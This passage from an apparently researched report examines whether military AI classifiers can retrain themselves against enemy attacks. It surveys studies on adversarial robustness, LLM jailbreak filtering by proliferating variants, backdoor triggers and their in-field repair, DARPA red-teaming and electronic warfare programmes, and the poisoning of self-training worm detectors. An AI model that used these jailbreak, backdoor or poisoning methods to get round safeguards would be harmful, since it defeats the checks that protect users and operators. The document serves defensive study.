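| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 37.44% | 61.09 hours | 61.09 hours |

Dai and colleagues emphasise that their method takes 27 hours in total, against 61 for the best retraining from scratch, with a union accuracy only 2.5 points lower. The time for a single update matters more to a force in the field, and that is 3.35 hours against 61. Worst-attack replay without the penalty reached a slightly higher union accuracy in the same total time, but did most of its computing after deployment. Its updates also grew from 4 hours to 8.45 as the list of attacks lengthened, because it has to generate every known attack for every image, while updates with the penalty stayed at around three hours. The penalty therefore moves much of the computing to before deployment, when there is usually more time.

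Most of the model's robustness came from training with the penalty before the updates, not from the updates themselves. Before it had met any of the three new attacks, the model already had a union accuracy of 31.27% over all four attacks. This fell to 15.29% after the first update, and after nearly ten hours of updates it was less than four points above its starting value.

Even the best of these models fails on more than 60% of images when the attacker can choose among four attacks the model has trained on. Fine-tuning also did relatively well on this dataset, but retraining from scratch gave better results on the two others that Dai and colleagues tried. These experiments all used digital attacks that the researchers could generate at will. A system that has only photographs of painted trucks would first have to create its training examples.

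### From one example to a thousand

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested that step on language models, using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers it was trained to refuse. Developers had published defences that others broke within hours, so the researchers assumed some jailbreaks would always get through and studied how well a system could block the next ones.

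Peng and colleagues took six types of jailbreak and gave the defence as few as one successful example of each. A separate language model summarised the strategy behind the example, then wrote about 1,000 variants that used it for different harmful requests. They call this proliferation. They compared five ways of using the variants. The best was to fine-tune an input filter, a smaller model that screens each prompt before it reaches the main model, on a mixture of variants and harmless prompts.

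After Peng and colleagues' filter had seen one example of each type of jailbreak, new jailbreaks of the same types succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Altered versions, for instance with a different encoding or an extra instruction, succeeded less than 1/15 as often. The filter refused slightly more harmless prompts than before. Much of the gain came from proliferation, in which a model writes variants of the observed examples for the filter to train on. When the filter was trained on the observed examples alone, about 12% of attacks in the two test sets combined still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when the full set of variants was added. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

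One of the five methods compared had a language model write text-matching rules that caught the example jailbreak and its variants. These rules worked very well on the same types of jailbreak but considerably less well on altered ones. The equivalent for images would be a rule that catches stripes of one width. It would pass a test on trucks seen earlier but fail when the enemy painted wider stripes.

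Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can recognise a harmful answer after the model has given it, though too late to stop it. In their experiments, another language model acted as the judge. The assumption is reasonable for a chatbot, whose answers stay on record for somebody to check, but a truck that a classifier misses leaves no such record. Peng and colleagues also say that rapid response suits failures that do little harm individually, which might include a drone overlooking a supply truck but not a system mistaking a civilian for a soldier.

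Another reason to expect less in a war is that Peng and colleagues fixed the altered jailbreaks in advance, so nobody designed them to beat the updated filter. They acknowledge that attackers who know about the technique may find ways to exploit it. The 15-fold reduction therefore measures how well the filter copes with variation, which is easier than coping with an opponent who has studied it.

### Retraining in the field against a backdoor

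A defender looking for a backdoor before deployment has to search for a trigger of unknown size, shape and colour, but once the system is in use, the attacker must reveal the trigger to activate the backdoor. *NNoculation* (Veldanda, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents a defence that exploits this, designed for a buyer who has downloaded an image classifier from an untrusted supplier and has only a small set of clean, labelled images.

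The buyer first retrains a copy of the classifier on those images with random noise added. This weakens the backdoor even if the buyer doesn't know the trigger, cutting the attack's success rate from above 90% to between 0% and about 43%. The buyer then runs the original and the copy side by side. They mostly agree on clean images, but the trigger often changes only the original's answer. When the two disagree, the system uses the copy's answer and quarantines the image.

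Once 200 images are in quarantine, the system trains a CycleGAN, a neural network that learns to convert one kind of picture into another without matched pairs. It learns to make clean images look like the quarantined ones, in effect by adding the trigger. The system applies it to the clean images, keeps their correct labels, and retrains both classifiers on the result. This avoids the labelling problem in self-training, because the labels come from images the buyer already trusts and nobody has to decide what the quarantined images show.

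Training the CycleGAN took about five hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card, while the classifiers kept running. Afterwards, the attack succeeded less than 4% of the time in every main test and 0% of the time in most. Accuracy on clean images fell by 3.5 points on average and 5.8 at worst. Veldanda and colleagues also tested an attacker who held one trigger back. Their face recogniser had three triggers (lipstick, highlighted eyebrows and sunglasses), and the attacker used only the first two until the system had repaired itself. The sunglasses then worked 6.67% of the time, and a second round of retraining reduced that to zero.

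The method needs clean data and an attacker who uses the trigger fairly often. When the repair had only two clean images per person to work with, the sunglasses trigger in a simpler backdoored model still worked about a third of the time afterwards. In most of the tests, 20% of incoming images contained the trigger, but the repair worked well against the sunglasses once the share passed about 4%. Veldanda and colleagues argue that an attacker who shows the trigger less often gains little, since few inputs are affected. That makes sense for a face-recognition service, but an army might save a backdoor for one morning's offensive, which could be over by the time 200 images were in quarantine.

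### Correcting inputs without retraining

Test-time defences either clean up each input before the model processes it or adjust the model slightly for each input. They need no examples of the attack, so in principle the grace period is zero.

Most defences that adapt at test time have done badly under independent testing. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-examined nine, using attackers who knew how each defence worked. None was significantly better than a good fixed model, and four made an already robust model weaker. The nine took between 2 and 518 times as long as a fixed model to process an image. The slowest had a reported accuracy of 51.02% under attack, but Croce and colleagues measured 3.7%.

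One defense's score was inflated because its developers had tested it mostly on clean images. They computed attacks on the fixed model and transferred them to the defended one, using software that returns the untouched image when an attack fails. The fixed model was fairly robust, so many attacks failed. With a proper transfer attack, the defended model's accuracy fell from the reported 57.76% to 52.2%, slightly below the 53.9% that the fixed model achieved alone.

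The effectiveness of a later defence, *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), depends heavily on what the attacker knows. *ATAC* protects CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. It flips and rotates an image to make five extra versions, then compares CLIP's internal representation of each with that of the original. The representations of clean images shift in scattered directions, while those of attacked images tend to shift in the same direction, because a small rotation disrupts the attacker's perturbation and the representation moves back towards the true content. When the shifts agree closely enough, *ATAC* pushes the representation further in that direction.

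Against a standard attack, the defence raised average accuracy over 13 datasets from 0.11% to 80.94%. That is suspiciously high, since CLIP reaches only 62.57% on clean images. Su and Balogh traced the result to the attack. An attack that simply pushes an image away from its correct label also reveals where that label lies, so the defence can reverse the push. When they used attacks that aimed at a particular wrong label, average accuracy on six of the datasets was 35.44%.

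The researchers then designed two attacks with full knowledge of the defence. One was meant to trigger the correction and send it the wrong way, and the other to avoid triggering it. Across six datasets, the defence's average fell from 76.67% to 7.21% under the first attack and 24.25% under the second. A rival defence scored lower under its own adaptive attacks, but an army that had planned on 77% would still have greatly overestimated its protection.

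Defenses that claim smaller gains may hold up better. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that shifts the image by a few pixels in different directions, realigns the model's internal features and averages them. Adding it to an adversarially trained model raised accuracy under a strong attack from 46.37% to 55.17%, or to 52.39% when the attacker knew about every shift and could calculate its effect. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, and the informed attacker needed eight times as long to compute each attack. The six-point gain against the informed attacker is small, but most of the other defenses failed this kind of test. However, the developers ran the test themselves, and Croce and colleagues showed that outsiders often find a stronger attack.

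Processing time can cancel a gain in accuracy. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) measured this for methods that adapt a model to natural image problems such as noise, blur and fog. The method that was usually the most accurate with unlimited time was outperformed in 211 of 240 tests under time pressure. The paper did not test deliberate attacks, but delay can offset accuracy gains there in the same way.

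In the most demanding of these tests, images arrived as fast as an unadapted model could process them, and the system lost any batch that arrived while it was busy. The method that usually scores best took about four times as long per batch as the unadapted model. It processed only a quarter of the images and got 46% of those right, so its overall score was 11.5%. The unadapted model scored 18.2%. A much simpler method, which adds about a millisecond per batch, scored 30.8%.

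Interrupting an adaptation could be worse than not starting it. Sreeram and colleagues gave each method one second of extra computing in total and then froze the model. Five of the six methods that update the model by gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, then had an accuracy of 0.1%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. A drone whose battery or processor forced it to stop halfway through an update could be left effectively unable to recognize objects, unless it had kept a copy of the old model.

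### Swapping in another model

A defender can also keep a spare model. If an enemy has stolen the model in use and computed attacks against it, switching to the spare turns a white-box attack into a black-box one and takes only as long as a software update. But attacks often transfer between models trained for the same task.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version they call shelved models. Blue splits its training data into several parts, trains an independent model on each, deploys one, and replaces it with another when it has credible evidence of a theft. When they split the data three ways, the models scored 10% to 12% under a black-box attack, compared with 18% for the full model, because each had learned from only a third of the images. The full model would score 8% after a theft, so switching to a shelved model would gain Blue two to four percentage points, but Blue would be using a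 weaker model until then. Zhang and colleagues thought the method might be worthwhile only where theft was very likely.

Another defence tested was to scramble the pixels of each image in a secret way before classification, which an enemy would find hard to copy. This made attacks much less effective but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%, because scrambling disrupts the patterns among neighbouring pixels that the model uses to recognise objects.

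Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, describe a better design that trains every version of the model on the full dataset instead of splitting it. They add a different set of artificial images to each version's training data, so the versions draw slightly different boundaries between classes. An attack computed on a leaked version fits that version's peculiarities too closely. When the owner retires the leaked version, its replacement comes with a filter that compares how the old and new versions respond to each input and rejects inputs that seem tailored to the old one.

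Shan and colleagues measure success by the number of breaches a model's owner can recover from before attacks on the leaked versions start to work on the current one. This number was between 7 and 10 for tasks that included face recognition and cancer classification. With earlier methods, which try to train sets of models that don't share weaknesses, it was less than one. Shan and colleagues also designed seven adaptive attacks, which typically reduced the number by less than one.

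These results assume that the owner notices each breach and that the model runs on a server, which limits how many queries the attacker can send to the new version. A drone carries its model with it, so an enemy could extract the model from a captured drone's memory. The owner would know which drones had failed to return, but not whether the enemy had recovered a working memory chip from any of them. If the enemy extracted each new version within a week of its release, a supply of ten versions would last about ten weeks.

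Replacing a model also doesn't protect against attacks that work on other models. If zebra stripes on trucks fool one classifier, a spare trained on the same pictures would probably miss the trucks too.

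## How quickly do armed forces adapt to enemy countermeasures today?

Armed forces have dealt with enemy countermeasures longest in electronic warfare, the contest to use radar and radio and to jam the enemy's. During the Cold War, the US military took weeks to months to respond to a new enemy signal. It now wants to do so in days or hours, though people still run most of the process. There is no public evidence that any armed force has fielded a system that retrains itself during a mission.

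### Libraries of known signals

A radar sends out radio pulses and listens for their echoes. A jammer on an aircraft transmits signals that hide or imitate the echo. The signal that works depends on the radar, so the aircraft must identify the radar first. Its receiver measures features such as frequency, pulse length and the gap between pulses. The system then looks for a match in a library of known emitters and applies the countermeasure that engineers have paired with that entry. The F-35 stores this kind of information in mission data files, which help the aircraft's systems tell friend from foe, according to *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.

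A lookup is fast, and it works as long as enemy radars behave as they did when they were recorded. That was a fair assumption for analog radars, whose hardware largely fixed their signals. DARPA expected that assumption to fail as programmable digital radars replaced analog ones, and expected later radars to sense their surroundings and adapt to interference. Many enemy systems can change their signals through software alone, according to Werner Dahm, who chaired the US Air Force Scientific Advisory Board in 2016.

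A library of radar signals quickly falls behind when a radar can vary its signal. For example, a hypothetical radar that can choose among 50 frequencies, 20 pulse lengths and 20 gaps between pulses has 20,000 possible signals. Engineers could broaden its library entry to cover them all, but the entry would then probably match friendly and civilian radars too.

### Adaptive Radar Countermeasures

DARPA started its Adaptive Radar Countermeasures programme (ARC) in 2012 to replace the lookup with something closer to reasoning. The aim was for an aircraft to generate a countermeasure against an unknown radar in real time, in four steps:

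1. Isolate the unknown signal. Pulses from hostile, friendly and neutral emitters arrive mixed together, and the software has to sort out which belong to the same radar.
2. Deduce the threat. A radar that is guiding a missile needs a more urgent response than one that is scanning the horizon.
3. Synthesise a countermeasure signal and transmit it.
4. Assess whether it worked, from changes in the radar's behaviour that the aircraft can observe over the air.

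A sister programme, Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE), applied the same idea to radio. It started in 2010, and its targets included battlefield radios and the phones used to set off roadside bombs. DARPA's *BLADE* describes the programme's purpose as moving countermeasure development from manual work in a laboratory to an adaptive system in the field.

Both programmes could get feedback from the enemy's equipment, because a radar may react to jamming while the aircraft is still listening. A drone's image classifier gets no such feedback when it misses a striped truck. Dahm described the ideal system as one that provokes the enemy's equipment, observes the response, tries a few signals and quickly finds one that works. Such a system wouldn't need information about the radar's design.

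### Test results and promises

In December 2014, BAE Systems announced that it would build a prototype in the second phase of DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) programme (*New Intelligent EW System to Counter Evolving Radar Threats*). Two years later, BAE's programme manager, Louis Trebaol, said the company had shown that it could characterise advanced threats and counter them adaptively in a closed-loop test environment (Mönch, *DARPA's Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) project*).

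In a closed-loop test, the simulated or real radar responds to the jammer, and the jammer responds in turn. This is much harder for the jammer than working against a recording, which doesn't react to it. But the people running the test choose how the radar behaves, and they can check from the radar's side whether the jamming worked. Trebaol's statement did not give a success rate, a response time or the number of radars involved.

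The announcement also described a third phase, worth $13.3 million, which would test the technology against the most advanced radars in the US inventory and prepare it for aircraft such as fifth-generation fighters. BLADE had already been demonstrated in flight in February 2016, according to Defense News' *Pentagon looks to adaptive EW systems to thwart future adversaries* (2016). Scientists developing these systems told Defense News that the technology could be on the battlefield within a decade.

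In December 2016, Dahm presented a study by the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board on uncertain and adaptive threats in electronic warfare. Dahm said existing systems were already adaptive in a sense, but the process of adapting took years. C4ISRNET's *What is the difference between adaptive and cognitive electronic warfare* (2016) reports that Dahm distinguished adaptive systems from cognitive ones, which the field tended to confuse. A cognitive system can enter an environment knowing nothing about the enemy's equipment, understand it and rapidly devise countermeasures. Dahm called this the "Holy Grail" and the hardest goal to reach. An adaptive system copes with some change but cannot do all of that. Dahm thought even simple adaptivity brought surprisingly large benefits and that the Air Force could realistically achieve it.

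The decade is now over, and the caution looks justified. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (December 2025) reported that some cognitive tools had reached testing and evaluation but that "full integration and operational use has not happened yet". It also described a $6.4 million Air Force contract from 2024, under which the Southwest Research Institute is developing algorithms to group millions of radar pulses and pick out signals missing from existing libraries. These tasks are roughly the first half of ARC's list. The Air Force was still paying for research on them eight years after BAE's closed-loop test, so the test probably did not solve them for real conditions.

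Raytheon flew a radar warning receiver with built-in machine learning on an F-16 in December 2024, FlightGlobal reported. A warning receiver tells the crew which radars are pointing at them. According to ASDNews' *Raytheon Demo 1st-Ever AI/ML-Powered Radar Warning Receiver* (2025), procurement for several types of aircraft was expected to begin in early 2025, but this doesn't establish that squadrons use the receiver. Running a trained model in flight is also different from training one there. A model can recognise signals better than a library does and still remain unchanged until engineers replace it.

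### The case for learning after deployment

Karen Haigh, a consultant who has worked on AI in embedded systems for more than 30 years, argues that a model fixed at delivery is inadequate because radio equipment so often encounters something new. Her lecture *Cognitive RF Systems* (Haigh, 2026), given to the IEEE Aerospace and Electronic Systems Society on 30 June, explains that exceptions are rare in most robotics but the norm in radio and radar. A single transceiver may have more than 1,000 settings to adjust. Systems must make decisions within milliseconds or less, often with no connection to other computers and little human supervision.

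One objection is that retraining image classifiers took hours and tended to damage what they had already learned. Haigh accepts that deep neural networks can't learn online from a single example, and proposes retraining only a small part of the system.

A deep network trained before the mission turns each signal x into a list of features, φ(x). A final layer then calculates a score for each class of signal:

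scores = Wφ(x) + b.

During the mission, the network that produces φ stays frozen, and the system retrains only the weights W and the offsets b, or replaces them with another fast learner. In a hypothetical system with 256 features and 20 classes, W and b hold 5,140 numbers, while the frozen network may hold millions. A small processor can update a few thousand numbers quickly. It could also store the features of old signals in little memory and replay them, which should limit forgetting.

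The system can learn only distinctions that the frozen features preserve. If a new enemy radar and a friendly one produce the same φ(x), they get the same scores whatever the values of W and b. Fast retraining therefore suits radars that combine familiar characteristics in new ways. A radar that differs only in ways the network learned to ignore would still require laboratory work.

Haigh's other way of handling scarce data is to build engineers' existing knowledge into the model. A purely empirical model has to learn how radio waves behave from examples, while a hybrid model starts with the physics and uses its few observations to fill in the rest. The system can then try two or three countermeasures and estimate how the untried ones would perform. This matters because an enemy's rarely used mode "may be lethal before we have multiple observations".

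Testers normally certify a finished model, but a model that keeps learning during a mission is no longer the one they certified. Haigh wants them to test the learning process instead: how much data it needs, how fast it learns, whether it remains stable, and whether it can judge its own confidence. The lecture argues for a design but reports no measurements from a fielded system. It also recommends moving from lookup tables towards full cognition in small steps, much as Dahm advised ten years earlier.

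### Did the jamming work?

A system that learns from its own actions needs feedback on their results. This feedback is fairly easy to get when the system is protecting its own side. An aircraft under jamming can try a remedy and check whether its own equipment works again. According to Defense News, that check lets the system learn from the episode.

When the system jams an enemy radar, the result appears on the enemy's screen, so the system has to infer it from the radar's behavior. Haigh's design compares the effects the system expected with those it observes, and ARC relied on the same kind of evidence. A radar that stops tracking an aircraft and goes back to searching may have lost its target, but the operator may also have switched modes for another reason or handed the target to a second radar. A radar may also keep transmitting as before while its screen shows nothing useful.

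Suppose a radar returns to searching after 60% of successful jamming attempts, and also after 30% of failed ones because of routine changes of mode. The system begins with no idea whether its new signal works, so it puts the chance at 50%. If the radar then returns to searching, the chance rises to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%.

If the radar keeps tracking, the chance falls only to 36%. If it returned to searching three times in a row, the chance would rise to 89%, provided the three observations were independent. The system therefore learns little from one attempt, and each further attempt means more time within range of the enemy's missiles. These percentages are invented, and nobody would know the real ones for a new radar. A system that guessed them wrongly would still draw confident conclusions from the same three observations.

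### The cycle that people run

The US Air Force is still in the kind of race that RAND's researchers saw in the radar contest of the Second World War, and it adapts mostly by hand. Air Combat Command describes a process in which staff detect threatening emissions, analyse what they mean for aircraft and crews, reprogram the mission data files and send them out. In the RAND study *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) found that current threats require much faster updates than the Air Force designed this process to deliver.

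The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the Air Force set up in 2021, handles electronic warfare (EW) reprogramming. Its earlier commanders described returning updates for the most important threats within three hours as a "moonshot". Colonel Larry Fenner, who took command in July 2024, said three hours was not fast enough but declined to set another number, because people who meet a target tend to stop there. DefenseScoop's *'We can go faster' on EW reprogramming* (2024) also reports his account of Rapid Raven, an exercise that tested how quickly the wing could work in a crisis. The wing was used to sending out mission data annually, but Fenner said the exercise showed it could go "pretty fast".

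A year later, the wing had in some cases halved the time it took to reprogram waveforms, the signals that jammers transmit. Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025) does not give the original time, so the new one could be hours or weeks. The improvement also doesn't show progress towards the three-hour goal, which is for updates that help an aircraft recognise a radar. To build a new jamming signal, the wing's engineers take the enemy system apart to find its weak points, design a waveform and test how much it disrupts that system. They go on to modelling or trials on a range only if the effect is strong enough.

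The three hours start only when somebody discovers the problem, like the grace period in continual adaptive robustness. In the air, discovery could easily take longer than that, because a crew that survives an encounter with an unfamiliar radar has to bring the recording home or send it over a link that the enemy is trying to jam.

Fenner sees that link as the weak point because the wing can't update anyone "if the data stops". The wing has considered moving some of its reprogrammers out of the continental United States and closer to the fighting. Fenner also wants software to take over parts of the analysis, but after touring an industry trade show in December 2024 was "not sold yet" on the tools there. Fenner's lesson from Ukraine is that cheap, expendable equipment, some of it commercial, is blunting much more sophisticated systems and multiplying the number of signals to analyse.

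Even a three-hour update cycle would mostly update an aircraft between flights, but a new radar can become dangerous within seconds. This is the strongest practical argument for letting the aircraft's system learn during flight. The argument is weaker for a painted truck, because it will still look the same the next day, when the system can have been updated.

### Defences for military AI models

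There is no equivalent of the reprogramming wing's long experience for image classifiers and other AI models. DARPA's main effort to protect them was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), which ended in 2024. Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, so GARD aimed to develop ones that would work against broad categories of attack.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the agency had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which could adapt them for military use. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports Turek's description of the defences as state of the art, without figures for how well they perform. DARPA's *GARD* lists four public products:

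- Armory, a virtual testbed for repeatable trials of defences
- the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software with which developers can attack and defend their own models
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical adversarial patches fool object detectors in the real world
- a set of "test dummies" from Google Research, each representing a common approach to building a defence, for researchers to practise on

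All four help people build and test a model. They could be part of a self-training loop, for instance by generating variants of a new attack, but none detects an attack in the field or decides when to retrain.

DARPA's next programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is a two-year effort to build a red team that attacks military AI systems under realistic conditions, to find out how much damage attacks do outside the laboratory. Most demonstrations gave researchers full control of the data and access to the model's workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). DARPA's *SABER* therefore describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as "largely unknown". The programme covers models that classify and perceive, but not language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence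 for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025).

The plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle by interfering with its perception. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Armed forces give drones autonomy partly so that they can carry on when jamming cuts off the operator, but an enemy who can mislead an autonomous drone's sensors may be able to redirect it. The second exercise tests this weakness. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says the tests go beyond the model because an enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors and the data links.

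The programme's measure of success appears in slides by Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The red team's effectiveness is

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed from 10 km/h to 6 km/h has P = 0.6. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P. The three weights θ (theta) sum to one. Lowering P, T or C raises R. The goal is for R to be 40% higher by the end of each exercise than in the first experiment.

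With equal weights and T and C both at 0.5, the attack on that vehicle gives R = 1.88. If the red team then halves its time and cost without slowing the vehicle further, R rises 45% to 2.73. To reach the 40% goal through damage alone, the red team would have to cut the vehicle's speed to about 1.4 km/h. A good score could therefore reflect a faster, cheaper attack rather than a more harmful one, which is reasonable because an enemy also cares about time and money. But the formula has no term for how long the defenders take to recover, so SABER could fully succeed by this measure without establishing whether any system can repair itself.

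DARPA has published no results from the exercises. It awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, so its work could run into 2028.

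## Can an enemy exploit a system that learns from attacks?

Yes, at least in experiments. Researchers have misled both worm detectors and image classifiers by choosing what those systems learned from, in one case without a single wrong label. The objection to self-training that follows from this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The system learns from inputs it meets in the field.
2. The enemy chooses some of those inputs.
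3. So the enemy partly chooses what the system learns.

The reasoning is sound, so a defender has to weaken one of its premises or limit the damage. Trusted reference data, delayed learning and quarantine restrict what the system learns from, so it no longer learns from everything it meets. Relying on features that are hard to fake limits the enemy's choice of what to show the system, since a truck needs wheels and an engine however its crew paints it. Caps on each update, robust statistics and rollback to an older version leave both premises in place, but are meant to keep the enemy's influence small or reversible.

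### Misleading a worm detector

The clearest precedent is a group of systems that researchers built twenty years ago to defend against computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine through software flaws. Worms spread faster than analysts could write signatures, the patterns that a network filter uses to recognise an attack. The systems therefore collected suspicious traffic, worked out what it had in common and wrote the signatures automatically.

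One of these systems, Polygraph, dealt with worms that change most of their bytes in every copy but still need a few fixed strings of bytes to exploit the flaw. Its simplest version made a signature from the strings that appeared in every captured sample and blocked traffic that contained all of them.

The researchers who built Polygraph then showed how to defeat it. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) describes a worm that carries extra strings it doesn't need. These strings appear in every sample, so the signature requires them. Once the filter starts blocking the worm, the worm leaves out one extra string and no longer matches. The system captures a new sample and corrects the signature, and the worm leaves out another. If the worm carries 400 extra strings, the filter misses every copy until the system has collected 400 samples.

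Newsome and colleagues modelled an outbreak among a million vulnerable computers, with the defence watching 1,000 addresses. A worm that only varied its bytes infected 4,990 computers before the system had the five samples it needed. With the extra strings, it infected 330,000. They also assumed that each new signature reached every filter instantly. They note that in practice the worm would spread freely for at least 400 times as long as an update takes. At three hours per update, which is the Air Force reprogramming wing's "moonshot" goal, that would be 50 days. A truck can't carry 400 decorations, but ten decorations and a daily update would still give the enemy ten days.

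Every sample in this attack was a real worm with the correct label. Correct labels therefore aren't enough to protect a self-training system, because labeling an object as a truck doesn't identify which of its features make it one.

Some designs resisted the extra strings. Hamsa, a rival to Polygraph, stopped adding strings once a signature was specific enough to avoid false alarms. In a variant of the attack where each copy carried a random selection of the strings, Hamsa missed 5% of worms after 100 samples, while Polygraph missed 70%. The extra strings also had little effect on another version of Polygraph, which weighted each string by how much more often it appeared in suspicious traffic than in ordinary traffic.

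That version had a different weakness. If the worm copied strings that occur together in a small share of legitimate traffic, the filter had to block that traffic or let every copy of the worm through. The attacker could choose which legitimate traffic to put at risk. The military equivalent would be a truck that copies the markings of ambulances or of the defender's own vehicles. The system could learn to ignore such trucks or to treat the markings as hostile, and either would help the enemy.

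Chung and Mok gave the name "allergy attacks" to attacks that make a defence block legitimate traffic. According to *Paper 4* (2007), a blog summary of their work, many signature generators used one method to detect an attack and a different one to write the signature. An attacker could therefore trigger the detector with traffic that led to a signature for something harmless.

Attackers can also add false samples. Polygraph's designers reported that it still worked when 80% of its suspicious traffic was noise, meaning harmless traffic collected by mistake. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, built their own copy of Polygraph and sent it one fake for every real worm. The fakes resembled the worm but lacked the strings that exploit the flaw. At this 50% noise level, Polygraph failed to produce a usable signature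 of any of its three types in 44% of trials in one set and 20% in another. With two fakes per worm, the figures rose to 62% and 85%.

The trials were small, with five worm samples in each, but they show that a system's tolerance of accidental errors does not reliably predict its tolerance of deliberate ones. A self-training system that handles fog, dust and mislabelled frames well could still fail when the enemy parks a cheap decoy beside each real truck.

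### Features that the enemy can't drop

Newsome and colleagues suggested finding the bytes that do the damage by watching the vulnerable program as the worm takes it over. A signature made from those bytes would ignore the irrelevant ones the attacker added. Perdisci and colleagues warned that even this analysis can't always prevent their attack.

A later project on malicious PDF files suggests how much such features can help. The National Academies' workshop report *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* describes work by Yevgeniy Vorobeychik of Washington University on "conserved features", which change if someone removes a file's malicious function. Only 7 of the roughly 1,000 features in a detector called Hidost were conserved. When Vorobeychik's team retrained Hidost on simulated attacks that could alter any feature, it resisted about 70% of attacks by an automated evasion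 tool. When the simulated attacks could not alter the conserved features, Hidost resisted all of the tool's attacks.

The team also tested this approach with a custom attack that exploited a bug in another detector, PDFRate. The attack beat a version of PDFRate that had trained on the evasion tool, but not one that had trained with the conserved features fixed. This is closer to an adaptive test than most defences get, but the attacks were evasion, not poisoning, and the same team ran both the attack and the defence.

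Conserved features are harder to find for a truck than for a malicious file. A researcher can remove the file's malicious function and see what changes, but nobody has an equivalent test for which features make a shape in drone video a truck. Engine heat and wheel tracks are harder to fake than paint, and a drone with a thermal camera could give them more weight. A decoy with a heater would still fool it, so this defence mainly makes decoys more expensive for the enemy.

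### How many mistakes can an enemy force?

The worm attacks defeated particular systems, but Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries* that no learner can avoid such attacks altogether.

Suppose the true signature consists of n strings, and the attacker can add lookalikes so that the learner has r equally plausible candidates for each. There are then rⁿ possible signatures. If a string has 16 candidates, the attacker can send a sample containing eight of them. The true string may be one of the other eight if the learner classifies the sample as malicious, or in the sample if the learner classifies it as harmless. In the worst case the learner is wrong and still has eight candidates left. Three more mistakes reduce them to one, so the learner can make log₂ 16 = 4 mistakes on each string.

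The theorem gives a minimum for any deterministic learner, however sophisticated. A learner that makes random choices can halve it on average. The minimum rises steeply if the learner must avoid one kind of error entirely:

| What the learner may do | Mistakes the attacker can force | With n = 10 and r = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Make both kinds of error | n log₂ r | 40 |
| Never flag a harmless input | n(r − 1) | 150 missed attacks |
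| Never miss an attack | rⁿ − 1 | about 1.1 trillion false alarms |

In this model, forbidding one kind of error makes the learner easier to manipulate. Yet an armed force has strong reasons to do so. A targeting system must not mistake a civilian car for a military truck, and a missile-warning system must not miss a missile.

Several of the assumptions favour the defender. Venkataraman and colleagues let the learner update after every sample and gave it only correct labels. The attacker knew which algorithm and features the learner used, but not necessarily how its owner had tuned it. Most importantly, the attacker could not change the true signature, so each mistake rules out some candidates and the learner eventually finds it. One algorithm, Winnow, provably does so with close to the minimum number of mistakes. Winnow is one of the few defences with a guarantee against an attacker who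 plans around it.

In a war, the true signature does change. When an enemy replaces stripes with spots, the system has to learn a new signature, not just rule out more lookalikes of the old one. If the attacker can change the signature, the learner may never converge. If the system discarded its old samples, an attacker could also keep it from ever finding the right signature, so Newsome and colleagues assumed that each new signature used every sample collected so far. Fine-tuning a classifier only on the newest attack made it forget earlier ones, which leaves it open to this kind of manipulation.

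The proof also shows that the minimum is lower, which favors the defender, when attacks have little in common with ordinary traffic. If at most half of a signature's ten strings ever occur together in normal traffic, the minimum for a common type of learner drops from 40 to 4. The attacker may do better than this guaranteed minimum. Still, the result suggests that learning from attacks is safer when the system is identifying a radar signal unlike any civilian one than when it is identifying a truck that looks much like a farmer's.

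### Moving a detector slowly

The enemy can also poison a system gradually, with inputs that never look suspicious. The numbers in the following toy case are invented.

A detector treats an input as normal if it lies within a distance r = 1 of a centre point c. To keep up with changing conditions, the detector moves its centre slightly towards every input x that it accepts:

new c = c + α(x − c), where α = 0.01.

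An input on the boundary lies at distance r, so it moves the centre by αr = 0.01. If the enemy keeps sending inputs on the boundary in the same direction, the centre will have moved by 5 after 5 / 0.01 = 500 inputs. The detector then treats an input at the new centre as typical, though it would have rejected the same input on the first day.

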